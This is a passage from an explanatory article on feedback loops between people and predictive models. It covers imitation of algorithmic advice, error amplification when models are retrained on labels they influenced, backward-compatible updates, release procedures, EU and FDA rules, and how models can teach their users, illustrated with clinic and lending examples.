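| First estimates of zero risk | 10.5% | 2.2% | 11.0% |
| Brier score of final estimates (lower is better) | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.219 |

The figure in the first row can rise through imitation as well as learning, because a person who gives the same number as the algorithm counts as "at least as accurate". First estimates improved much less when measured against what the defendants actually did. People who always saw the advice did not clearly beat people who never saw any. Noti and Chen found an advantage on both of their main accuracy measures only among people who got selective advice, including a group whose advice came from a program that already had access to the outcomes.

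People who imitate an algorithm can lose good judgments of their own, as the estimates of zero risk show. The algorithm never gave a defendant a risk of zero. People without advice did so about one time in ten, and those estimates were more accurate than their average. People who constantly saw the algorithm's numbers almost stopped giving estimates of zero, while people who got selective advice continued to give them without losing accuracy.

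Suppose a court retrained the algorithm on people's estimates. The zeros among those estimates would have been its best evidence of which defendants are very safe, but constant advice would have removed most of the zeros before retraining began. People would then agree with the algorithm more often because they had stopped providing information it lacked.

The group shown advice selectively also saw a differently worded message, which told them that their estimate was probably wrong. Noti and Chen could not separate the effect of this message from the effect of showing less advice, so their experiment does not prove that showing less advice protects people's judgement. Constant advice can also teach people, since those in Green and Chen's lending task apparently learned from it.

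### When errors pass into the labels

Most studies of the retraining half of the loop are simulations with hospital records. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly flags a patient and staff switch from treatment to palliative care, the patient may die because of the error. The death then enters the training data and makes the prediction look correct.

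In a follow-up, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, named the process error amplification and wrote it as a rule for the recorded label:

$$\hat{y}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y=1\\ 1 & \text{if } y=0,\ \text{the model predicts } 1,\ \text{and staff act on it}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *y* is what would have happened without the error. The intensive-care case is a self-fulfilling prediction, since the patient really dies. The rule fits equally well when the error changes only the record, as when a doctor at the clinic writes "fracture" because the model suggested one.

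In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would die even with full treatment. The model flags 70 of those 100 and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. In the worst case, staff give all 250 flagged patients palliative care and all 250 die.

| | If staff had ignored the model | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 |
| Flagged patients who died | 70 of 250 (28%) | 250 of 250 (100%) |
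| Deaths that the model had flagged | 70 of 100 (70%) | 250 of 280 (89%) |

The model has caused 180 deaths, even though its record has improved on every measure. In the 2020 study, Adam and colleagues suggest that a hospital treat a jump in the last figure after deployment as a warning sign. A silent trial, in which the hospital runs the model without showing anyone its predictions, cannot detect the problem because nobody acts on the errors.

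The 2020 study simulated this process with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays in Boston. A model retrained each year did better than one never updated when errors did not affect the labels, but worse when they did. In another test, repeated retraining left the AUC almost unchanged while the share of survivors wrongly flagged kept rising. Retraining had raised every patient's score without changing the order of the patients, and AUC depends only on that order.

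How fast a model deteriorates depends partly on the clinicians who use it. In the simulations, false alarms grew more slowly when clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement instead of the model. In their 2022 study, Adam and colleagues compared two cases. In the first, the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors and clinicians caught a random half of those errors. In the second, a stricter model wrongly flagged 10% and clinicians caught none. Both initially corrupted about the same number of labels, but the first model deteriorated less. The clinicians had caught errors of every size, while the stricter model had removed only the borderline ones.

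The choice of model and threshold also matters. In the simulations, large neural networks fitted the corrupted labels more closely than simple models did and deteriorated faster, unless the researchers used standard techniques to limit how closely the networks fit the data. A threshold chosen for the best initial results wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of them did slightly worse at first but better after several years of updates.

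These are worst-case simulations, and most assume that staff follow every prediction. Real examples are harder to find. Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of the Zestimate, the house-price model of the property website Zillow, which found that the model amplified pricing errors and that its overestimates inflated prices. The process can also begin with people. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how differences in diagnosis rates between patient groups can lead to ever larger errors. For instance, if doctors rarely look for a disease in young women, the records will make it seem rare in young women, and doctors who rely on those records will look for it even less.

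### When people correct the model

The same loop can improve both learners, as clinic A and the knapsack experiment suggest. Whether it does depends on how often people repair the model's errors and how often they spoil its right answers. If they fix a share *c* of the errors and spoil a share *s* of the right answers, assisted quality is

$$\Delta(u)=u+c(1-u)-su$$

Suppose doctors fix 40% of the model's errors and change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Whether their changes help overall depends on how accurate the model already is. The table shows what happens with 1,000 X-rays.

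| Model's quality | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Assisted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 78.5% |
| 80% | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 84% |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 89.5% |

At 90%, the model makes so few errors that the doctors' changes do slightly more harm than good. If their habits stay the same, repeated retraining brings quality to *c*/(*c* + *s*), which is 0.40/0.45, or 89%. At that point doctors still change about 9% of the answers, half of them for the worse. So frequent disagreement is no better evidence of quality than growing agreement.

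In this example, doctors would improve quality more by spoiling fewer right answers than by catching more errors. Quality would settle at 94% if they halved the share of right answers they spoil, and at 92% if they fixed 60% of errors instead of 40%. But if they gradually adopted the model's mistakes, as the participants in the face experiment did, and came to fix only 20% of its errors, quality would settle at 80%.

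People are more likely to fix errors if they have information the model lacks. A doctor can press on the patient's wrist and ask where it hurts, and the loan officer could telephone the bakery. It also helps if an answer is easier to check than to produce. In the knapsack problem, adding up values is far simpler than finding the best set, though some people still chose the worse answer. There is no such check for a faint line on an X-ray.

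It also matters whether people's mistakes are random or shared. If each doctor misreads one X-ray in five at random, most doctors still give the right answer for any given type of fracture, and a model that learns the most common answer will be more accurate than any one of them. But if the doctors all tend to miss the same type of fracture, the model will learn to miss it too.

An accurate model can improve people's own judgement. In the dot experiment, working with the accurate algorithm reduced the average error of people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a follow-up where 50 people used only that algorithm, errors fell by 3.6 points, or 0.64 standard deviations. People gave these estimates before they saw the algorithm's, so they were not copying its answers. But people also learned from the biased algorithm, and were less aware of doing so.

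Advice can reverse people's existing biases. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to describe strangers from their photographs. AI recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes eliminated and reversed the bias. But the contradicting advice spread less well, which suggests that a model's advice reinforces people's errors more easily than it corrects them.

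### Keeping some labels independent

Clinic B could have discovered its problem by doing detailed scans on just 50 patients picked at random in the last round. On average, these would reveal about 20 wrong diagnoses, compared with about 4 if clinic A did the same. Chance is unlikely to hide a difference that large.

Scanning only the patients whose doctor changed the model's answer would be cheaper, and in the first round it would show that A's doctors were right and B's were wrong. But it stops working as the doctors and the model converge. By the third round at clinic B, they agree on 97.5% of X-rays, and almost all the remaining errors are in those X-rays, so this approach would miss them.

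Where a definitive test is too expensive or risky, Sühr and colleagues recommend following up with patients or having outside experts verify diagnoses. The experts should see neither the model's answer nor the first doctor's. Ideally, they should also never have worked with the model, since doing so might have influenced even their unaided judgement.

The clinic can also have its own doctors judge some cases without the model's answer. Adam and colleagues propose choosing a random fraction of patients, to avoid disrupting the work, and recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see the prediction. The difference shows how much the model influenced them, and the decision log described earlier has a place for both opinions. Long-term users may give the model's answer even before seeing it, so the clinic can compare them with new recruits or with doctors at a partner hospital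 that has no model.

When the clinic retrains the model, it can give less weight to decisions that merely followed the model's answer. Suppose 100 patients have a faint line on their wrist X-ray, which the model classifies as a harmless shadow. Sixty of them have a fracture. The system withholds the model's answer from the doctors of ten patients picked at random, and those doctors correctly find six fractures. The doctors of the other 90 patients accept the model's answer.

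| Weight of each decision that followed the model | Estimated share with a fracture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| 0.1 | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| 0 | 6 of 10 (60%) |

With full weight, the model has almost nothing to learn from. Removing the weight makes the estimate right on average, but it then rests on ten patients and could easily be 30 points off. A weight in between makes the estimate steadier but pulls it back towards the old mistake. This works only if the system picks the ten patients at random rather than letting doctors choose them.

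A doctor can agree with the model without having followed it. If she recorded "no fracture" before seeing the same answer from the model, her judgement supports that answer and deserves full weight, subject to the caution about long-term users. The lower weight applies when a doctor switched to the model's answer or accepted it without first recording a judgement.

Without such records, the clinic has to use cruder methods. In the 2020 simulations, the best available fix was to drop every new case that the model had flagged. This came closest to the result Adam and colleagues got by removing exactly the corrupted labels, but it also discards the correct alarms, leaving few new examples of the patients the model most needs to recognise. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, similarly suggests that removing outcomes the model may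 have influenced could reduce contamination when hospitals retrain.

In the 2022 study, Adam and colleagues used credit-risk data to test three automatic methods for detecting corrupted labels, and none found them more reliably than chance. The methods look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data, but a label that the model has corrupted fits the model's predictions very well.

Labels from before the model's introduction are worth keeping because they are the only ones it certainly did not influence. In the 2022 simulations, updating more often did no additional harm as long as the original data stayed in the training set, but it made the model deteriorate faster when each update dropped the oldest cases. A lender in a changing economy may still have to drop old loans from its training data. A clinic can more easily keep its old X-rays, since broken wrists look much the same from one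 decade to the next, but if it buys a new X-ray machine, it will need new independent labels for the new images.

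## Updating a model that people have learned to use

Once the clinic has labels it can trust, it can train a better model. But its doctors have learned to work with the old one. They know roughly where it makes mistakes, and they check its answers more carefully there. A new version can be more accurate overall and still lead to more wrong diagnoses if it makes mistakes where the doctors have stopped checking.

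A hypothetical clinic uses a model to help read 100 X-rays, 70 of adults and 30 of children. The model gets 20 wrong, all of them children's. The doctors have noticed this, so they follow the model for adults and read every child's X-ray themselves, misreading three of the 30. The clinic then installs a new version of the model, and the doctors continue as before.

| | Old version | New version |
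|---|---|---|
| Model's errors on adults | 0 of 70 | 10 of 70 |
| Model's errors on children | 20 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Model's errors in total | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong final diagnoses | 3 | 13 |

The update harms only the doctors who had learned something about the model. Doctors who followed every answer would have gone from 20 wrong diagnoses to 15.

Some of the harm can last. If all ten new errors are among the 20 patients over 75, the doctors may eventually discover this and read those X-rays themselves too. At their usual error rate they would misread two of them, so the clinic would have five wrong diagnoses instead of three, and the doctors would have more X-rays to read.

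### Measuring compatibility

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, borrowed a term from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Their compatibility score for a new version of a model is

$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

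The clinic's old version was right on 80 X-rays and the new one is still right on 70 of those, so *C* is 0.875. The score covers every case, whether or not anyone trusted the model on it. A clinic with a decision log can also calculate *C* for only the cases where doctors used to follow the model. In this example, those cases are the 70 adults, which gives 60/70, or 0.86.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether compatibility matters by hiring online workers to play a game in which an AI adviser labelled objects as defective or not. The true labels were random, so the only thing players could learn was where the adviser failed. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The adviser was right 80% of the time at first and 85% after an update halfway through the 150 rounds.

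For some players, the update only removed errors, and they did better than before. For example, an adviser that had failed on blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, the update introduced a new kind of error. These players did worse than players whose adviser had not changed, because they had to relearn when to trust their adviser.

The game's rewards show how long such a loss can take to earn back. A player who knows exactly where the old adviser fails earns $3.20 per 100 objects. If an update like the clinic's removes 15 errors and adds ten that she doesn't expect, she earns $1.20 per 100 until she relearns, and $3.40 afterwards. If relearning takes 100 objects, she earns $2.00 less over that time than she would have with the old adviser. She then gains only 20 cents per 100, so she needs another 1,000 objects to make up the difference. If an organisation updates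 its model every few weeks, its users may never have time to recover the loss.

### Training a compatible update

Ordinary retraining doesn't take into account which cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 cases and a second on 5,000, using data on credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. For credit risk, a simple model's AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.77, but its compatibility, the share of the old model's right answers that the new one kept, was only 0.66. For hospital deaths, compatibility was as low as 0.40. A first model trained on 200 cases is very crude, and a lender that retrains each year on mostly the same loans should lose fewer right answers.

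Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss *L* that training minimises:

$$L_c=L+\lambda D$$

*D* is the new model's loss on the cases the old version got right, and zero on all other cases. With λ at 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts double. As Bansal and colleagues raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little drop in accuracy, but further gains required larger drops.

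The compatibility score has a weakness when people use a model to rank cases. Because it counts right and wrong answers, the organisation must choose a threshold that turns each percentage into a yes or no, and the score depends on that choice. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example in which both versions of a model rank every patient perfectly, yet compatibility is 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the new version's threshold.

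They use pairs instead, each made up of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, as in the AUC:

$$C^R=\frac{\text{pairs that both versions rank correctly}}{\text{pairs that the old version ranks correctly}}$$

The two versions' AUCs set a lower limit on this measure, provided that the new AUC is at least as high as the old:

$$C^R\ge\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{old}}+\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{new}}-1}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{old}}}$$

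The AUC of Scotland's SPARRA score rose from 0.781 in version 3 to 0.799 in version 4. These AUCs imply that version 4 still correctly ranks at least 74% of the pairs of patients that version 3 ranked correctly, but they can't rule out that the update reversed the other 26%.

Ötles and colleagues also built a training penalty from this measure and tested it on records of 8,577 intensive-care patients. In one setting, it raised rank-based compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966, so the share of correctly ranked pairs that the update reversed fell by about a third. The AUC was 0.009 lower, which could be due to chance (95% interval, 0.030 lower to 0.011 higher). They did not test whether clinicians work better with the more compatible model, and nobody yet knows what value is good enough. They suggest the threshold-based score for alerts triggered above a fixed risk, and the rank-based score when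 staff compare patients.

### Patients who lack the new data

An average over all pairs can hide a group that an update treats much worse. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied updates that add a kind of data only some patients have. They used data from 78,475 emergency department visits to predict, three hours after arrival, which patients the hospital would admit. One update retrained the model on the same inputs, such as age and vital signs. Another added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. Each version flagged the 20% of patients with the highest scores.

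| | Admitted patients without lab results who were flagged | All admitted patients who were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 18.8% | 35.9% |
| Lab results added | 4.2% | 38.4% |
| Lab results added, separate thresholds | 18.7% | 38.1% |

Adding the test results helped overall. For every untested patient the model missed as a result, it flagged about three more tested patients whom the hospital later admitted. But untested patients almost disappeared from the list, although nobody had learned anything new about them.

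Most of the drop occurred because the model learned that patients without tests tend to be less ill, which is true on average. The hospital admitted 23% of untested patients, while the model with the old inputs predicted 34% and the one with lab results predicted 27%. The update therefore improved calibration for the same patients it moved down the list, and a routine calibration check would have supported it. However, an early alert may matter most for patients whom nobody has examined closely yet.

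The third row shows the most effective remedy, which gives untested patients the same share of the list as before. It worked almost as well at a second hospital. The update there had cut the share of admitted untested patients who were flagged from 22.6% to 4.9%, and separate thresholds brought that share back to 22.4%. The remedy does not guarantee fairness within the untested group. At the first hospital, it flagged 11.7% of admitted untested Black patients, compared with 14.2% under ordinary retraining.

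These updates were simulated on past records, so the results measure missed alerts, not harm to patients. Doctors may also order tests because they already expect to admit someone, which would exaggerate the effect. When Siddappa and colleagues predicted intensive care or death instead, a list of the top 5% included 23% of the untested patients who had that outcome, down from 31%. A lender could cause the same problem by adding bank-account data that only some applicants agree to share.

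### What compatibility costs

An exact copy of the old model is perfectly compatible with it but corrects none of its errors, so an organisation should also report the share of old errors that an update fixes, which is 15 of 20 in the clinic's example. In the hospital-admission test, Siddappa and colleagues found that the penalty developed by Ötles's team made the update more compatible and raised the share of admitted untested patients it flagged from 4.2% to 11.3%. But with the penalty, the update corrected only about 6% of the pairs of untested patients that the old model had ranked wrongly, compared with 14% without it.

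The compatibility penalty also depends on accurate labels. If doctors have adopted the model's errors, or treatment has changed the outcomes, the records mark some of the old version's errors as correct, and the penalty makes the new version more likely to keep them. The clinic can avoid this by applying the penalty only to cases with independent labels.

Compatibility is most useful for choosing between candidate versions that are about equally accurate. If a less compatible version is much more accurate, it may be better to release it and teach people where it fails. Compatibility also matters less when staff are new or when the log shows that they never learned which answers to doubt.

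### Thresholds set for an earlier version

An organisation fits its rules, as well as people's habits, to a particular version of a model. Suppose the clinic accepts the model's answer without a doctor's review whenever the model's confidence is at least 90%. With the old version, 500 of 1,000 X-rays pass this threshold and ten of those answers are wrong, a rate of 2%. The new version tends to give higher confidence scores, so 700 pass and 42 are wrong, a rate of 6%. The new version may still be more accurate overall, but the 90% threshold no longer keeps errors among the unreviewed answers as low as the clinic intended. The clinic has to reset the threshold using X-rays that the new version was not trained on.

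A system that learns from every correction needs this continually. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CARE for yes-or-no decisions, in which the AI decides when it is confident enough and a person decides otherwise. Each human answer corrects the AI's predictions for similar cases and helps to reset the confidence threshold.

Training and checking the model on the same answers could make it look better than it is. CARE therefore keeps several extra copies of the model, each trained without one part of the reviewed cases, and checks each copy on that part. The reviewed cases are also unrepresentative, so CARE weights each one by how likely the system was to select it, much as a lender can weight its approved loans. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong final decision stays below a chosen limit at every step, even as the model changes.

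In tests on four tasks, CARE needed 25–81% fewer human answers than the comparison methods. On videos of workplace hazards, with a 5% error limit, it sent 21.7% of cases to a person, compared with 57.1% for a method that set a threshold for the original AI without improving its predictions.

The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so errors in one group can still exceed the limit. It also assumes that new cases resemble earlier ones and that the human reviewer is always right. In the tests, the datasets' reference labels stood in for human answers. If real reviewers got 10% of those hazard videos wrong, they would add about two percentage points of error, even before the model learned from their mistakes.

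### Releasing a new version

None of these studies tested a complete release procedure. The procedure below, for a lender replacing version 4 of its model with version 5, combines their findings with the earlier advice on missing and late outcomes.

The lender first chooses the training window, the years of loans from which the model learns. A longer window contains more defaults, but a shorter one better reflects current conditions. The lender can train one model on two years of loans, another on four and a third on six, then test all three on the most recent loans with final outcomes, which it keeps out of training. Any loans it approved at random are worth keeping in the training data for longer, because they are few and costly to replace.

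Next, the lender runs version 5 silently for two or three months, scoring every application with it but showing officers only version 4's scores. This can expose technical faults, such as a missing data source, before they affect anyone. But it can't show how officers will respond to version 5, and version 4 still influences the loans they make in those months.

The silent run also lists the cases where the advice would change. The lender refuses applicants with a risk of 25% or more, and 1,000 applications might divide like this.

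| | Version 5: below 25% | Version 5: 25% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4: below 25% | 640 | 40 |
| Version 4: 25% or more | 70 | 250 |

The share of applicants below the limit rises from 68% to 71%, but the advice changes for 110 applicants. The lender should sort these cases by type of business and by which data are missing, and ask experienced officers to read a sample. It should also use past loans with known outcomes to calculate compatibility and the share of the old model's errors that the new one fixes. If a group has moved above the limit for no good reason, the lender should correct the model or its thresholds at this stage.

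The lender then tells its officers what has changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for when users can't understand how or why an update has changed a model's behaviour. A doctor might enter the same facts for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses, and the later diagnosis isn't necessarily the right one. Hatherley adds that a doctor who works at two hospitals can face the same conflict if each hospital retrains its own copy of the model.

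People may not notice a change for the worse by themselves. According to research summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), users often keep trusting a system after an update has reduced its performance, and even a bare notice that a model has changed can help to repair trust after failures. A useful notice is more specific. For example:

> Version 5 replaces version 4 on Monday. It often gives seasonal businesses a higher risk score, because version 4 missed many of their defaults. It is less reliable than version 4 for businesses that have recently moved. Please call those owners even when the score is low.

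After the release, the lender watches how often officers override the score in each group, because overrides appear within days, while most defaults take months. If officers override low scores for relocated businesses no more often than they did under version 4, the notice has not worked. If they suddenly override many of the high scores for seasonal businesses, they may be following old habits or using information that version 5 lacks. The reasons they record can help show which. The lender should keep version 4 ready and decide before the release what would make it switch back.

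### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

A provision in Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in the AI Act Explorer, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. The provision does not mention users who have to relearn a changed model.

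The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this provision to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A model that scores only companies may fall outside the first category. The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Providers will also need a plan for monitoring their systems after release. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

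The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI seek approval for future updates in advance by submitting a plan for them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then introduce the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. A maker could include a compatibility test in the plan, for example by promising not to release a version that gets wrong more than 5% of the cases its predecessor got right.

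## Whether the model should teach people or only help them

A careful release preserves what officers already know about a model. The organisation also has to decide whether the model should teach them more about borrowers. Advice that leads to the best decision today can leave officers no better at deciding the next case, while a harder lesson may lead to a few mistakes now but make them better at deciding later.

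Many weather apps, for example, show humidity, which people know how to read, even though the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air feels. Showing humidity prevents misunderstandings today, but users never learn to read the dew point.

### A doctor with three tests

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study this choice with a mathematical model. An algorithm chooses which facts about a case a person sees, and the person makes the prediction. Each fact has a true weight *a*, and the person believes that its weight is *h*. If the facts are unrelated, measured on a common scale, and the person knows the average outcome, her expected squared error is

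$$\text{error}=\sum_{\text{hidden}}a^2+\sum_{\text{shown}}(a-h)^2$$

Hiding a fact from the person adds the square of its weight to her prediction error, because she has to predict without it, while showing her the fact adds the square of her mistake about its weight.

In their example, a doctor uses up to three tests to estimate a patient's risk.

| | True weight | Doctor's weight | Cost if hidden | Cost if shown |
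|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Test 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should show tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925. Showing all three gives 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 the doctor would get with no tests. Test 1 is the most informative, but she relies on it so heavily that she does better without it. A test whose true weight is positive helps only if the doctor's weight for it is above zero and less than twice the true weight.

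The answer changes if the doctor sees more patients. She learns a test's true weight only by using it, and in the simplest version, one use is enough.

| Tests shown | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Total after 2 | Total after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |
| Tests 2 and 3 | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.2725 |

Teaching gives a lower total error from the third patient on. After a hundred patients, the doctor who never saw test 1 has a total error of 9.0, and the doctor who saw all three still has 0.25.

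### Patience and speed of learning

Most people need more than one attempt to learn, and an organisation may care more about today's patients than next year's. Noti and colleagues represent the organisation's patience with a number δ between 0 and 1, where each case counts δ times as much as the one before. The same number can describe staff turnover. If a doctor has a probability of 1 − δ of leaving after each case, she will see 1/(1 − δ) cases on average.

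Suppose each use of a test leaves a fraction *w* of the doctor's mistake about its weight. Showing the test is then worthwhile if

$$\frac{a^2}{1-\delta}>\frac{(a-h)^2}{1-\delta w^2}$$

For test 1, this gives the following break-even points.

| Mistake remaining after each use | Lowest δ at which teaching pays | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 10 |
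| 99% | 0.99 | 90 |

Teaching even a very slow learner is worthwhile if she is expected to see more than about 90 cases, because the benefit of reading the test correctly lasts for as long as she works.

Noti and colleagues prove several results for any kind of learning in which a person's beliefs move steadily towards the truth. The algorithm can always get the best result by showing the same set of tests for every patient. Starting with easy tests and introducing hard ones later has no advantage, because any test worth learning should be shown from the start. As patience increases, the algorithm chooses more informative tests, and above some level it picks the most informative set it is allowed, however badly the doctor reads it at first. People who learn faster also get more informative tests.

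The assumption that practice leads to the truth is strong. A loan officer who never sees how refused applicants would have repaid may use a fact hundreds of times without learning how much weight it deserves. The model also leaves out a more direct way to teach. If the hospital knows that the doctor gives test 1 too much weight, it can tell her so, as a feedback report with task information would, and avoid most of the early losses.

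Hiding test 1 from the doctor also raises an ethical question. Noti and colleagues point out that no formal line separates simplifying a problem for someone from manipulating them. It seems harmless to choose a familiar throat swab over an unfamiliar blood test, but not to send patients for an invasive test just because the doctor reads it well, when the alternatives are more informative.

### When the algorithm is wrong

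The algorithm's estimates of the true weights, the doctor's beliefs or how fast she learns may be wrong. Since the algorithm only chooses tests and leaves the prediction to her, a wrong estimate does harm only if it changes which tests she sees.

Test 3 reduces the error for a single patient by 0.0075. If the algorithm estimates the test's true weight as 0.09 instead of 0.1, it calculates a benefit of 0.0045 and still shows the test, so the doctor's error doesn't change. If it estimates the weight as 0.07, the calculated benefit falls below zero, the algorithm drops the test, and the doctor's error rises by 0.0075. The tests that are easy to drop by mistake are therefore the ones that reduce the error least. A mistake about how fast the doctor learns does the most harm when her beliefs are far from the truth.

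This is reassuring only if the doctor learns from real outcomes. In Noti and Chen's earlier experiment, people whose only feedback was an algorithm's estimates picked up its tendencies. If the doctor learned that way, she would also learn the algorithm's mistakes.

### When the facts are related

The advice to show the same facts every time also depends on the facts being unrelated, which is rarely true of a patient's test results or the details in a loan file. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) extends the model to related facts, which leads to different advice.

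A person who can't see one fact may infer it from another. In one example, an AI system always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures to a doctor learning to diagnose pneumonia. She never sees oxygen readings, so she never learns how much they matter. An X-ray gives her some idea of what the reading would be, so she still takes oxygen into account indirectly, but she gives it the wrong weight.

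Suppose two facts each have a true weight of 1, and a loan officer sees only the first. She knows its weight and gives the second no weight.

| Correlation between the facts | Error if she never learns the second weight | Error if she has learned it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The lender shows her only the first fact in every row. If the two facts are unrelated, learning about the second helps her only if she will see it. If they are closely related, seeing the second fact in a few cases improves all her later predictions from the first.

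Guan and colleagues prove that the best plan varies the facts at first and then, unless two sets are equally good, settles on one. They call this "explore-then-commit". For two equally important facts, shown one at a time to someone who starts by giving both no weight, varying them pays once the correlation exceeds

$$\rho^\star=\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta/\alpha^2}}$$

where each use of a fact divides the remaining mistake about it by α. With α at 1.1, the limit is 0.62 for a person who will see ten cases on average and 0.23 for one who will see a hundred.

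In the simulations, the best fixed plan had a total error about 8% above the optimum at a correlation of 0.5 and almost twice the optimum at 0.99. The varied phase also grew longer as the correlation rose. In one example, the best plan needed no variation up to a correlation of 0.5, but it kept switching for 49 cases at 0.6 and for more than 150 at 0.99. When people could see two facts out of three, the varied phase averaged fewer than 24 cases.

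The plans' performance fell by only 1.5% when the AI system's estimate of how fast people learn was off by 50%, but it fell by 19% when the system's model of how people infer hidden facts was equally wrong. All the participants were simulated, and they inferred hidden facts as well as the data allowed. Still, the advice is easy to try. A lender could rotate the facts on a new loan officer's summary screen for her first few dozen applications, then settle on the most useful ones.

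### When the expert also teaches the model

In both of these models only the person learns. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023), by Dov Te'eni and colleagues, describes a system they designed in which the expert and the model teach each other. Their software, Fusion, helps cybersecurity experts classify messages from online forums about drug trafficking and hacking. In each cycle, the expert and the classifier give each other feedback, and both adjust how they represent the categories.

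For example, the classifier might label a message about "fresh stock" as drug dealing and highlight the phrase. The expert knows that members of this forum use it to mean stolen passwords, so she corrects the label. Later the classifier highlights a slang word that often appears in messages about drugs. She hadn't noticed the word before, and she starts looking for it herself.

Te'eni's group developed Fusion in two case studies and then ran two experiments that tracked both learners over eight cycles. Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues report in *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier account of the case studies, that experts clearly improved the classifier's performance over time, while both sides developed their understanding of the categories. A later application to warning signs of cyberattacks, which Cohen, Te’eni and colleagues describe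 in *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, also made detection more accurate.

The classifier's improvement is easier to demonstrate than the expert's. An expert with a fuller idea of what a drug-dealing message looks like may classify messages better on her own, but only a test without the classifier would show it. The correct label also depends largely on expert judgement. As at clinic B, growing agreement between the expert and the classifier would not prove accuracy, so some messages need labels from experts who have never used the system.

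### Who should look for new ideas

Teaching people also takes time that they could spend on other work. *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, by Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, studies how a whole organisation should divide up its learning. It uses agent-based simulations, in which many simulated people and machine-learning systems follow simple rules.

Their first finding is that machine learning can reduce the need for people to explore, which means searching for new ideas instead of refining familiar ones. A lender's staff might use a model to identify mobile food stalls as good borrowers, and concentrate on assessing them properly. This can work only if the model has data on unfamiliar cases. Retraining a model on approved loans does not make it explore, so if officers also stop lending to unusual applicants, neither they nor the model will learn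 about those applicants.

Sturm and colleagues also found that human adjustments to the machine-learning systems were mostly beneficial, but could help less or do harm under certain conditions. In the earlier X-ray example, the same correction habits improved a weak model's answers but slightly worsened a strong one's. An organisation that once gained from its staff's corrections should therefore check whether they still help as the model improves.

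The third finding is that in turbulent environments, where knowledge goes out of date quickly, relying on what the machines had learned could help, but only with a large investment in setting them up and coordinating them with people. *Organizational Learning and Enactment in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, 2024) reports follow-up simulations in which the best division of work depended largely on how people learn, and also on letting both people and AI change the organisation's surroundings as well as adapt to them. These results come from simulated organisations, so they are more useful for suggesting questions than for deciding how many hours an officer should spend on training.

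### Detection rates after AI in colonoscopy

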